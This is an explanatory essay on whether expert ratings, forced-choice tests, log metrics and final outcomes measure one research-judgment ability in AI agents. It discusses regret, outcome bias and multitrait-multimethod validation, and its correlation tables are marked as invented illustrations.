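# Construct validity of research judgment in AI agents: do the different measures capture one ability?

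## Research judgment and the four ways it is measured in AI agents

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to choose well among research directions, experiments and stopping points when nobody knows the right choice in advance. A direction here is any line of work a researcher could pursue next, from a whole project to a single experiment. Research judgment now matters in AI agents as well as people, because these agents (systems built on language models that plan, write code and run experiments over many steps) can carry out much of the research process on their own. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares agents' proposals with later human papers, points out that researchers understand agents' taste far less well than their ability to execute.

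Evaluators measure research judgment in AI agents in four main ways. They ask experts for ratings, set forced-choice tests, compute metrics from agents' logs, or look at a project's final results. All four are called measures of research judgment, but whether they measure the same ability is an open question.

### One decision, four records

Suppose an agent has forty hours of computing time to raise a small language model's score on school mathematics problems. It plans to filter the training data, keeping only the cleanest worked solutions. After eighteen hours it has run three experiments and the score has not changed. It could try a fourth filter or reconsider whether the data was ever the problem, but it decides to drop filtering and change the training method.

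For an expert rating, an experienced researcher reads the log up to hour eighteen and scores the decision. The scale might resemble the one in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which AI safety researchers used to score research proposals from 1 (comparable to typical language-model output) to 5 (comparable to the work of a full-time researcher). One expert might give the switch a 4 because three flat results look like enough evidence against filtering. Another, who has seen a filter work on the fifth attempt, might give it a 2.

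For a forced-choice score, a test designer stops the project at hour eighteen, writes two options for what to do next, and has the agent pick one. An item in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) reads: "Which option is the better next move for this project?" The designer also needs an answer key that sets which option counts as correct. If the key follows what human researchers did on a similar project, and they kept filtering, an agent that picks the other option gets a zero. The format also leaves part of the work untested, because the agent doesn't have to come up with the options itself.

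A process metric is a quantity that a program computes from the log, such as the number of failed runs before the agent changes its approach, which is three here. It is easy to compute and needs no expert. But three is a good number only if filtering really was a dead end, which the log alone does not show.

The final outcome is the result at hour forty, such as a gain of two points on the mathematics problems. The developers wanted this kind of improvement from the start, but it depends on the decision as well as factors such as competent code, the size of the budget and a lucky random seed. Nobody ran the fourth filter, so we don't know whether it would have produced a larger or smaller gain.

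The four measures of the same decision are a 4, a 0, a 3 and a gain of two points. Disagreement on one decision means little. But if it persisted over hundreds of decisions and dozens of agents, and the agents that experts rate highly did no better than others on the tests or in their results, it would suggest that the measures don't capture one ability.

### What the published definitions cover

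Some of the disagreement could come from the definitions, which differ in two respects: which decisions they include, and what makes a choice right.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, gives one of the broadest definitions of taste. He says it guides every open-ended decision in a project, including which problem to take on, which odd results to follow up, which experiment will separate two explanations, when not to pursue a lead, and which finding to centre the write-up on. The stuck agent's decision clearly fits this definition.

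*TastyBench*, an early attempt at a benchmark for language models, uses almost the same wording and credits the idea to Nanda and to Chris Olah, another researcher in the same field. It divides taste into a strategic part (choosing what to work on) and a tactical part (deciding how to do the work). Its proxy covers only the strategic part and is based on how quickly papers gather citations. The score therefore reflects only one decision at the start of a project, although the definition covers the whole project.

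A narrower and much more exact definition comes from Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and to propose research ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they tie both halves to citations. If c_t(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t after publication, and E marks an expected value, then the paper's potential impact is the running total

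I(p) = E[c_1(p)] + E[c_2(p)] + E[c_3(p)] + …

with the sum cut off after a fixed number of years in practice. A model's judgement capability is how often it picks the paper with the higher I(p) from a pair that matches in field and date. Its ideation capability is the average I of the ideas it proposes when it starts from a given paper. A model has strong scientific taste if it scores high on both.

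Unlike published papers, newly generated ideas have no citations to count, so Tong and colleagues trained their proposing model on comparisons made by their judging model. The proposer can therefore learn the judge's errors. If the two models later looked equally good by the judge's standards, that would be weak evidence for a single underlying ability, since the judge's comparisons were used to train the proposer.

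Other definitions use people's preferences instead of long-run impact. *IdeaTaste* uses the research community's preferences. It froze the literature of a research area at the end of 2025, had agents write proposals from that snapshot, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers the same community published in 2026. The agents' main weakness was turning research directions into concrete approaches, more than finding the directions that people went on to work on. This hints that having good ideas may involve more than one ability. *TIGER* (2026) uses individual preferences, training a separate model for each researcher on that researcher's own ratings of candidate ideas. Two researchers can therefore make opposite choices and both be right, whereas Tong and colleagues give each pair of papers one correct answer for everybody.

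Baig and colleagues score a model by whether it can identify which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. They say this targets one aspect of research judgment.

Tong and colleagues, *IdeaTaste*, *TIGER* and *TASTE* all deal with ideas or proposals before anyone has run an experiment. None of them covers the agent at hour eighteen, which has three failed experiments behind it and must decide whether to stop. The items in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* come closer, since they concern the next move in an existing project. The paper also includes a version in which the model predicts which direction the original researchers would choose. A model could correctly predict a choice it considers a mistake, so the wording of the question can change its answer.

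An agent can therefore score high on one of these tests and still lack any skill at a decision that is central to another definition. Whether the abilities nonetheless correlate is an empirical question, and discussing it requires some terms from psychology.

### Construct, reliability and validity

Driving ability can't be observed directly, so institutions infer it. An examiner sits in the passenger seat and gives a mark, which is an expert rating. A theory test with multiple-choice questions about junctions and stopping distances gives a forced-choice score. Some insurers fit a box that counts hard braking, which is a process metric. The driver's accident record over the years is a final outcome.

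A construct is an attribute, such as driving skill, that nobody can observe directly and that people infer from several indicators. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is claimed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing of attributes such as personality.

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when it is repeated with other raters, other items or another run. It has to be checked first, because a measure that gives inconsistent results is unlikely to agree with another measure. Research judgment is hard to measure reliably. When Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers score 135 proposals, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of colleagues 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement reached 68 percent after the researchers had discussed their disagreements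 in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgments that a rater held with strong confidence. The higher figure therefore leaves out the cases on which raters were less sure.

Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. If the theory test and the examiner both measure driving skill, people who do well with one should tend to do well with the other and have fewer accidents. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure isn't picking up some other construct. A theory test with long, convoluted questions, for example, may mostly measure reading ability. For AI agents, the most obvious other construct is coding skill. It affects final outcomes more than the other measures, because an agent with mediocre judgment can finish ahead of one with excellent judgment by writing much better code.

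Agreement between measures can also be misleading. Two multiple-choice tests may agree because some people are good at multiple choice. Psychologists use the term "method variance" for differences in scores that come from the way of measuring rather than from the trait, and they have statistical designs for separating the two. Agreement between an expert's rating and a final result is therefore stronger evidence of a shared trait than agreement between two forced-choice tests.

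### One skill or many

Nanda holds that making good judgments is a fairly general skill, and that getting better at one part of research often helps with all the others because they draw on the same conceptual frameworks and knowledge of the field. If so, scores on the four measures should correlate reasonably well, and a narrow test such as choosing between two proposals would give some evidence of how an agent acts in the middle of a project.

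Nanda's view is based on experience of research and mentoring, and it comes with qualifications that matter for measurement. Nanda expects the parts of the skill to develop at different speeds. Feedback on an experiment's design can arrive within hours or days, while feedback on the choice of a project can take months, so people improve at designing experiments much sooner. Nanda also says that taste often carries over poorly from other fields. This account predicts that a beginner can design experiments well but choose projects badly, even though the skill is supposed to be general.

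Oliver Sourbut's essay *You can't skip exploration* (2025) states the opposing position most fully. Sourbut divides research productivity into three factors: how many experiments a researcher runs, how much the researcher learns from each one, and how well the researcher chooses them. Taste belongs to the third factor and is a learned sense of the value of information, meaning which experiments are likely to reveal something useful. People acquire it by running experiments in a domain or by learning from others who have. Even a very clever newcomer has no instinct for which tests will be informative about a new material or an unfamiliar mathematical object. Taste also loses value as the frontier of a field moves and good intuitions go out of date, which can happen very fast in AI.

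Sourbut argues that taste can still look general because people differ in how keen they are to explore, how much they learn from experience and how they plan their next steps, and they carry these differences from field to field. The essay therefore describes two components: a somewhat transferable set of habits (playfulness, open-mindedness, planning for novelty) and a domain-specific taste that comes only from experience in the domain. Sourbut also distinguishes the ability to come up with good proposals, like a chef, from the ability to tell good proposals from bad ones, like a food critic. Tong and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between proposing and judging.

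Nanda and Sourbut both allow for some transfer and some specialisation, but they disagree about how much, and this disagreement can be tested. If Nanda is right, an agent with good judgment in one field should keep much of its advantage in another. If Sourbut is right, different measures may agree well within a field, but the ranking of agents should shift considerably between fields, and a score should become less informative as the field develops.

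Research judgment can also be divided by the kind of research it is applied to. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors distinguished taste in research with easy-to-verify results from taste in research with hard-to-verify results, and taste in safety research from taste in research that makes models more capable. The author expects developers to build tests for the easy-to-verify kind by default and train models to do well on them. If taste in easy-to-verify research and taste in hard-to-verify research are different skills, models could become very good at the first and stay mediocre at the second.

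### What the answer changes in forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress already treat research judgment as one ability. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will automate coding, then AI research as a whole, and how quickly progress will go after that. It describes research taste as how good an AI is at choosing research directions, selecting and interpreting experiments, and so on, and represents all of this as one quantity in its equations.

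Research effort equals taste times the rate at which a company completes experiments, so doubling taste is worth as much as doubling that rate. Taste follows a lognormal distribution among human researchers, so each additional standard deviation multiplies it by a constant factor. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has 3.70, which implies a factor of roughly 1.5 per standard deviation. An AI's position on the same scale rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software.

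In the fastest scenarios, taste alone sustains the acceleration. Better taste produces better AI, which has still better taste, and each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. The authors call this a taste-only singularity. It occurs if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and it has a 38 percent chance under one author's parameter choices.

The forecasters themselves say the evidence behind the human scale is thin. A reader pointed out that, by this rule, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas about 50 times better, and said they had no idea whether that was valid. One of the forecasters replied that the model also includes limits on taste, and cited a survey of 12 people. The forecasters used the survey answers to calculate the ratio of two gains per standard deviation, one between the 90th percentile and the top researcher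 and the other between the median and the top. An exponential scale implies a ratio of 1, and the median answer gave 1.01 for a population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for a population of 100. The forecaster advised taking this "with a huge grain of salt."

Even with many more respondents, such a survey could only support the shape of the curve, because asking how far the top researcher's taste exceeds the median already assumes that researchers can be ranked in a single order. If choosing projects and choosing experiments are separate skills, and AI improves at them at different speeds, then one growth rate describes neither properly. A commenter on the same forecast similarly objected that it seems to treat taste as "a generic competence", when people accumulate taste from experiments and it wears out. Another suspected that coding ability and research taste might be two ends of one spectrum,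 from small tasks to large ones, in which case the model is wrong to separate them.

A third commenter thought that experiments on the question already existed and listed three papers: one in which researchers rated ideas, one in which people carried the ideas out, and one in which models predicted experimental results. The commenter concluded from them together that the research taste of models from about a year earlier was roughly at the level of a PhD student at a top institution, or higher. That may be correct, but it assumes that all three kinds of score share one scale, which is in doubt.

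Some forecasts depend less on research taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from an organisation that evaluates AI models, does not assume superhuman taste, yet gives late 2032 as its median date for more than 99 percent automation of AI research and development. Assumptions about taste mainly affect how quickly the fast scenarios unfold.

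### How often benchmarks come with evidence of validity

Weak evidence of validity is common in AI evaluation generally. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 53.4 percent presented evidence for construct validity, even though an argument that the tasks came from real work could count as evidence. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers' coding was only moderately consistent, with an average agreement of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

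The audit predates the research-judgment tests described above, so it provides a base rate but did not evaluate them. Two of its other findings bear directly on whether judgment is one ability. Developers defined the target as a composite of several abilities in 61.2 percent of the benchmarks and as a single whole in 36.5 percent, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite separately. In 35.2 percent of the articles, developers compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, which is the minimum needed to claim convergent validity.

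## What counts as the right choice when the other directions were never tried

A test of research judgment would have to compare the direction an agent chose with the directions it passed over, but nobody tried those. This problem doesn't arise for coding skill, because evaluators can run the code and check whether it works.

### Regret

Suppose an agent can choose from a set of directions D. Each direction d has an expected value V(d), which is the average worth of what pursuing it would yield, given what was known at the time. If the agent picks direction c, decision theorists call the shortfall its regret:

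regret = (highest V(d) in D) − V(c)

Regret is zero for the best available choice and grows as the choice gets worse. An agent with good research judgment has low regret on average.

An evaluator can't compute regret because they see only one result, Y = V(c) + noise, where V(c) is the value of the chosen direction. The noise includes every kind of luck, such as the random seed, so even V(c) stays uncertain. The evaluator has no results for the other directions, such as the fourth filter that the agent at hour eighteen never ran.

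The definition has two other problems. First, the options in D can rarely all be listed. A forced-choice item offers two, but a researcher mid-project could do almost anything next, and the best option may be one that nobody has thought of. Second, V(d) depends on who is choosing. A direction that takes a thousand small runs is worth more to an agent that can easily do them than to a doctoral student who can't. The right choice for the agent may therefore differ from the right choice for the people whose decisions supply the answer key.

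### Good choices, good results and good execution

A choice is good given the evidence if V(c) is high, and it turns out well if Y is high. The agent executes it well if the code and analysis do what the plan required. A choice can easily meet one of these conditions and fail another, though people often treat them as one thing. For example, the agent at hour eighteen could be right to drop filtering and still gain nothing because of a bug in its training script, or it could be wrong to drop filtering and gain two points from a lucky seed.

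Execution is the easiest of the three to separate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has the model under test describe experiments in words, while a second agent, the same one for every model, writes and runs the code. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose small experiments based on recent papers on language processing and passed the proposals to separate executors.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, did the reverse. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished research directions, and agents had to turn each one into a paper. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions that the scientists set. Because the scientists chose the directions, an agent's failure on this test doesn't show that it would choose a bad direction. But in about half of the problems, the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question,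 so the score still depends partly on its judgment.

### How little one result reveals

Luck is much harder to remove. Suppose direction A succeeds 30 percent of the time and direction B 20 percent, so A is clearly the better choice. If a team runs each direction once, and the two results are independent:

- A alone succeeds in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent of cases.
- B alone succeeds in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 percent of cases.
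- Both succeed or both fail in the remaining 62 percent.

In most cases the comparison is a tie, and when it isn't, it favours the worse direction more than a third of the time.

A real evaluator has even less evidence, because they see the result of only one of the two directions. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the agent is equally likely to have picked the better or the worse direction. A success raises the probability that it picked the better one from 50 to 60 percent, since 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. A failure lowers it to about 47 percent.

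Repeating each direction helps, but it takes many runs. An experimenter who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between A and B, at the usual 5 percent significance level, needs roughly 290 runs of each. Differences between agents are likely to be even smaller. An agent that always picks A succeeds 30 percent of the time, and one that flips a coin between A and B succeeds 25 percent of the time. Telling those two agents apart with the same chance of detection and significance level takes about 1,250 projects each.

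Outcomes measured on a continuous scale give more information than success or failure, but they are still quite noisy. Jaffe and Sherburn ran models six times on each task and estimated that the best model used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the human experts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

### Outcome bias

Evaluators who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the outcome, which psychologists call outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the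 odds were the same.

The result has held up in a sample much larger than the original twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The bias also appeared among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

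Showing raters what the other option would have yielded may not help. In another study with monetary gambles, Baron and Hershey found that people rated a decision maker's thinking as better when the option not chosen had turned out poorly. If somebody ran the fourth filter, its result could sway raters too.

However, Baron and Hershey describe two cases in which outcomes are legitimate evidence about a decision. When an evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a good result is some evidence that the decision-maker knew something useful. When similar decisions recur, their results show how likely each outcome is. The first case matters for AI agents because an agent's log records the files it read and the results it saw, but not what the model absorbed in training, so a surprising success could reflect knowledge that the rater lacks. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern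 World* notes that an evaluator may also fault a decision-maker for failing to obtain information. For example, an agent that skipped a two-minute check before an eighteen-hour run deserves a lower rating regardless of how the run turned out.

The simplest precaution against outcome bias is to hide the outcome from the rater. Evaluators can also screen raters for the bias. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a test that pairs rather bad decisions with good outcomes, so evaluators can tell from the ratings who judges decisions by their outcomes.

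Some automated judges deliberately use what happened later in a run to assess an agent's earlier actions. In *DENSE* (2026), a model reads the agent's complete log and labels each action. It is instructed to consider whether later events undid the action or made it redundant, even if the action looked reasonable at the time. This makes sense for helping an agent do better on its next attempt, but it would be unfair as a score for judgment.

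Hindsight can also correct a judge's mistakes. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) has a model rank 2,849 actions from 167 logs as it sees more of what followed each action. In one household task, the full log helped the judge identify which earlier steps the agent needed before it could heat a mug. The log showed what each action contributed, but an action can contribute a lot by luck.

### Substitutes for the missing answer

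Nobody knows V, so every test uses a substitute answer key. Each substitute rewards something besides judgment, and only some can credit a good direction that nobody tried.

**Expert preference** can credit an untried direction because the expert only needs to read the proposal. It also rewards clear writing and closeness to the expert's own school of thought. Kanke found that model judges favored the familiar. They ranked obvious follow-up experiments higher, and their first choices were less likely than a random pick to go beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Human experts may or may not share this preference, but any test that relies on a judge's taste needs a check for it.

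*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* counts the next step that a paper's authors recommended as the right choice. Each item pairs that direction with one taken from a similar paper. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the recommended direction was closer in wording and topic to the project's description, so a program that always picked the more similar option would score 80 percent, higher than any of the eight models. A model can get credit for choosing a direction that nobody has taken yet, but only if the paper's authors thought of it. Trehan and Chopra, who built the test, acknowledge that the alternative could be the better direction and call the score "author alignment" instead of accuracy.

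Judging proposals by **what the field later published** rewards conformity. A proposal scores well in *IdeaTaste* if it resembles papers from 2026, so a good idea that nobody took up gets no credit. Most human papers would also look unusual by this standard. When *IdeaTaste* compared the 2026 papers with one another, they matched on only 11 to 14 percent of their ideas, with rarer matches given more weight.

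To find out whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, *IdeaTaste* had experts rate some of them without knowing their source. The experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest, which suggests that most of them were weak. But the experts belong to the community whose choices formed the answer key, so they may have overlooked the same opportunities. A low average also doesn't rule out a few excellent ideas among the unmatched proposals.

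Only papers that were written can be cited, so citations can't directly measure the value of a direction nobody tried. For new ideas, Tong and colleagues use their judging model's predictions instead. Citations also depend on execution, since a good idea in a badly done paper may attract few readers. Trehan and Chopra point to earlier research which found that citation counts reflect author visibility, venue prestige and professional networks more than research quality.

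Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses **hindsight from the same session** to judge which choice was better. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a detour that set the work back. Various models saw the session up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, then judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher did.

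This key favours suggestions that resemble whatever eventually worked. The judge can rate an untried step as better, but it has no result for that step. The selection of moments also puts the human at a disadvantage, as Anthropic acknowledges. This effect can be strong enough to reverse the ranking of directions A and B. Among the cases in which A fails, B does better in a fifth and never does worse, so B looks like the better choice even though A is. Anthropic also reports a practical ceiling, the score of an answer written by a model that saw the whole session. No agent could be expected to reach it by judgment alone, because the answer draws on information that didn't exist when the choice was made.

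**Artificial tasks with known values** are the only ones in which regret, or how far a choice falls short of the best one, can be computed exactly. A designer can build a simulated laboratory and set the success rate of every line of research. An agent then gets full credit for a good direction even if no other agent has picked it, but none for a direction the designer left out. It may also score well by working out how such tasks are usually built. A high score is weak evidence of how well the agent would choose in research where nobody has listed the possibilities.

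Two recent designs combine some of this control with real experiments. In Kanke, the executors attempted all 415 proposed experiments, including those the agents ranked last, so the agents' choices could be compared with the options they rejected. The agents' first choices beat a random pick but not the experiment written first. Running every experiment was feasible because each was limited to 45 minutes on one machine. However, each experiment gave only one noisy result, and the comparison covers only the five options that each agent proposed. The three models that rated the experiments' value had also seen the results, so outcome bias may have affected their ratings.

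Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with human experts instead of trying to find the best possible direction. At least two experts attempted each of eight tasks with the same coding agent and budget as the models. A model that matches the best expert's score in half the computing time counts as having twice the taste. Any series of experiments that raises the score within the budget can earn credit, even one that no expert considered. However, the tasks' results are quick and easy to check, and the research problem is chosen in advance.

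### What makes an idea worth pursuing

Philosophers of science study a question closely related to V, namely what makes an idea pursuitworthy, or worth working on before anyone knows whether it is true. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, distinguish pursuing an idea from accepting it. A scientist needs strong evidence to accept an idea but only promise to pursue it, so they can reasonably spend months on a hypothesis they don't believe.

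Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, turn this into a formula, building on a model by the philosopher Nyrup. The pursuitworthiness of a hypothesis H is the expected epistemic value of pursuing it (what researchers can expect to learn) minus the expected practical cost. Pursuit can end with researchers accepting H, rejecting it, or remaining undecided, so the expected epistemic value is

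value(accept) × P(accept) + value(reject) × P(reject) + value(undecided) × P(undecided)

where each P is the probability of that ending if researchers pursue H.

Giving credit for rejecting a hypothesis can change which direction is the better choice. Suppose accepting a hypothesis is worth 10 points, rejecting one is worth 4, and reaching no conclusion is worth 0. Direction A leads to acceptance 30 percent of the time, rejection 10 percent and no conclusion 60 percent, for an expected value of 3.4. Direction B leads to acceptance 20 percent of the time, rejection 70 percent and no conclusion 10 percent, for an expected value of 4.8. If both require the same resources, B is the better choice even though it leads to acceptance less often.

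Informative failures are common. Each experiment in Kanke's study came with a prediction that its result would pass a stated threshold. Model reviewers judged half of the sound experiments that missed the threshold to be informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis. They judged a fifth of the sound experiments that passed to be inconclusive. An answer key that counts only successes would mislabel many of these experiments.

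Recent progress is also a poor guide. *What Should We Do in Science?* points out that a new line of research can't have successes before somebody develops it. An old one may stall for reasons unrelated to its promise. Duerr and Fischer give the example of general relativity, which advanced quickly after 1915, stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 while most physicists worked on other things, and then revived. If a test in 1940 had scored physicists by the recent progress of the theories they chose, anyone working on general relativity would have scored poorly.

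Philosophers disagree about what to look for instead. Duerr and Fischer look for the prospect of virtues such as explanatory power, simplicity and coherence with other knowledge. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that four cases from physics deserve pursuit even though they lack the traditional virtues, because a model can also merit pursuit by being radically new or easy to test. In *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (2025), Fischer judges an experiment by what researchers would learn from it, how likely it is to succeed and how feasible it is. In *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* (2023), Virmajoki argues that the merits of any such criterion depend on which futures of science one considers.

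DiMarco and Khalifa (2022), in *Sins of inquiry*, argue that a pursuit is open to criticism when it breaches the norms for asking and answering questions. This is useful for evaluating agents, because a rater doesn't need to know what the best experiment was to fault one that couldn't have answered its question. Duerr and Fischer object that such norms give little help in choosing between projects that compete for the same resources. The objection seems right, and it suggests that raters can identify bad choices more reliably than they can rank good ones.

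### Is there anything to measure?

A sceptic could argue that without a true answer, a score for picking the right direction measures only agreement with whoever wrote the answer key.

The usual reply is that psychologists measure anxiety and intelligence even though no one can look up a person's true level of either. They check whether different indicators agree and whether those indicators predict the outcomes they should. Research judgment also has consequences that evaluators can observe. One project can't show whether A was a better choice than B, but if A is generally better, people who choose it should succeed more often over several hundred projects. If evaluators assigned directions at random, they could estimate the average value of each kind of direction, although the value of any single untried direction would remain unknown.

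The reply doesn't cover every case. Duerr and Fischer accept that two competent evaluators can weigh the same considerations differently and both be rational. Then there may be no single best direction, and a test that marks one option as correct measures which evaluator the agent agrees with. Test designers could drop those items or count both options as correct.

The comparison with anxiety and intelligence also sets a demanding standard, because agreement between indicators is weak evidence when they share a flaw. Expert preferences, authors' next steps, later publications and citations all come from the same research community. If that community undervalues a direction, an agent that chooses it will tend to score poorly on all four, and the agreement will look like evidence of poor judgment.

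## How to test whether several measures capture one trait

The usual way to validate a psychological test is to correlate its scores with a criterion, which is an accepted record of what the test should predict. An employer can check a typing test against typing speed on the job, but there is no such record for anxiety or creativity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed construct validation for these cases. One of the constructs it mentions is the "ability to plan experiments", which is part of research judgment.

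### Validation without a criterion

Cronbach and Meehl doubted that an expert's opinion should serve as the criterion for judging a test. In one of their examples, a psychologist tests whether counting the dots in a figure is a sign of compulsive rigidity by comparing it with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as that. If several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, the proper conclusion is that they share a common factor. Similarly, when an AI agent's forced-choice score disagrees with an expert's rating, either could be wrong.

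Cronbach and Meehl wanted a theory that connects the construct to observations, rather than a criterion. A theory of research judgment might predict that agents with better judgment waste less computing time on dead ends, and that they keep their advantage when another program writes the code. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Having several possible explanations makes it easy to excuse a failed prediction, so Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who revises the theory to test it again on new data.

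People who use a construct also need to share roughly the same theory of it. If one psychologist defines aggressiveness as open attacks and another also includes hidden hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test is valid and the first that it is invalid. Definitions of research taste differ at least as much as these two definitions of aggressiveness.

Cronbach and Meehl preferred to estimate how valid a test is instead of calling it valid. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16 percent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity and at most 84 percent is relevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, a tentative lower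 limit for the relevant share is 36 percent. A similar calculation for research judgment could use coding skill in place of arithmetic, but only if judgment is independent of coding skill by definition.

A poor criterion can still be a useful starting point. People first checked thermometers against how hot things felt, then found that thermometers were more consistent than touch and fitted physical laws better. Expert ratings of agents could be a similar starting point, even if a better measure eventually replaces them.

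### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations to separate the effects of trait and method.

One of their examples shows how misleading a single correlation can be. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes to fathers and bosses correlated 0.64, which on its own suggests a general attitude to authority. But the researchers also measured the attitudes with a checklist, and the interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated −0.10.

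The matrix below applies the design to AI agents, using invented correlations. The two traits are research judgment and implementation skill, which is how well an agent writes and runs code. Three methods measure each trait. Experts rate both traits from the agent's log. On forced-choice items, the agent picks the better of two next experiments to test judgment, or the correct one of two code changes to test implementation. The log metrics are the share of computing time that goes to approaches the agent keeps, for judgment, and the share of runs that finish without an error, for implementation. Suppose the correlations come from several hundred unrelated agents, so chance has little effect on them.

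| | Rating: judgment | Rating: implementation | Choice: judgment | Choice: implementation | Log: judgment | Log: implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: judgment | (0.74) | | | | | |
| Rating: implementation | *0.29* | (0.74) | | | | |
| Choice: judgment | **0.56** | 0.17 | (0.59) | | | |
| Choice: implementation | 0.19 | **0.64** | *0.27* | (0.74) | | |
| Log: judgment | **0.56** | 0.17 | **0.49** | 0.17 | (0.54) | |
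| Log: implementation | 0.22 | **0.72** | 0.19 | **0.72** | *0.24* | (0.86) |

The cells should follow this pattern:

- Bold cells compare the same trait across different methods. They must be high, which is the evidence of convergent validity.
- Italic cells compare different traits within one method. They should be lower than the bold cells, or the method matters more than the trait.
- Plain cells compare different traits across different methods. They should be the lowest, apart from any real correlation between the traits.
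- Cells in brackets are reliabilities and should be as high as possible.

This version passes because the three measures of judgment correlate 0.49 to 0.56 with one another, well above their correlations with any measure of implementation. Those lower correlations (the plain cells) are above zero because agents with better judgment also tend to be somewhat better at implementation, which isn't a problem.

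The next version has the same reliabilities but fails:

| | Rating: judgment | Rating: implementation | Choice: judgment | Choice: implementation | Log: judgment | Log: implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: judgment | (0.74) | | | | | |
| Rating: implementation | *0.65* | (0.74) | | | | |
| Choice: judgment | **0.12** | 0.05 | (0.59) | | | |
| Choice: implementation | 0.04 | **0.16** | *0.55* | (0.74) | | |
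| Log: judgment | **0.09** | 0.04 | **0.12** | 0.04 | (0.54) | |
| Log: implementation | 0.05 | **0.20** | 0.06 | **0.20** | *0.57* | (0.86) |

Here the scores depend mostly on the method. An expert who likes an agent's tidy log gives it high marks for everything, and an agent that is good at two-option questions does well on both the judgment and the implementation questions. The expert ratings would look reliable on their own. The correlations reveal the problem, because the judgment ratings correlate 0.65 with the implementation ratings and only 0.12 with the forced-choice test of judgment.

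Campbell and Fiske also wanted the relationships among traits to show the same pattern with every method. Checking this requires at least three traits, because two traits have only one relationship between them.

A matrix can also fail when all the correlations are similar. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of social intelligence whose three subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, and at least as strongly with subtests of ordinary mental alertness that used other methods. So the data did not support treating social intelligence as a separate trait. The same could happen with research judgment if its measures correlate as strongly with general capability as with each other.

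Measures often fail such tests. In most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected, method influenced the correlations more than trait did. One of their better examples was a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and their teammates on 22 personality traits. For the four most valid traits, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated between 0.31 and 0.46. Correlations of that size between two measures of research judgment would be respectable by the standards of psychology at the time.

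### How measurement error hides agreement

The attenuation formula shows how far unreliable measures lower an observed correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

In the passing matrix, expert ratings and forced-choice scores for judgment correlate 0.56. Dividing by √(0.74 × 0.59) to correct for measurement error gives an estimated true correlation of 0.85. In the failing matrix, the same correction raises the correlation only from 0.12 to 0.18, so measurement error doesn't explain the weak agreement.

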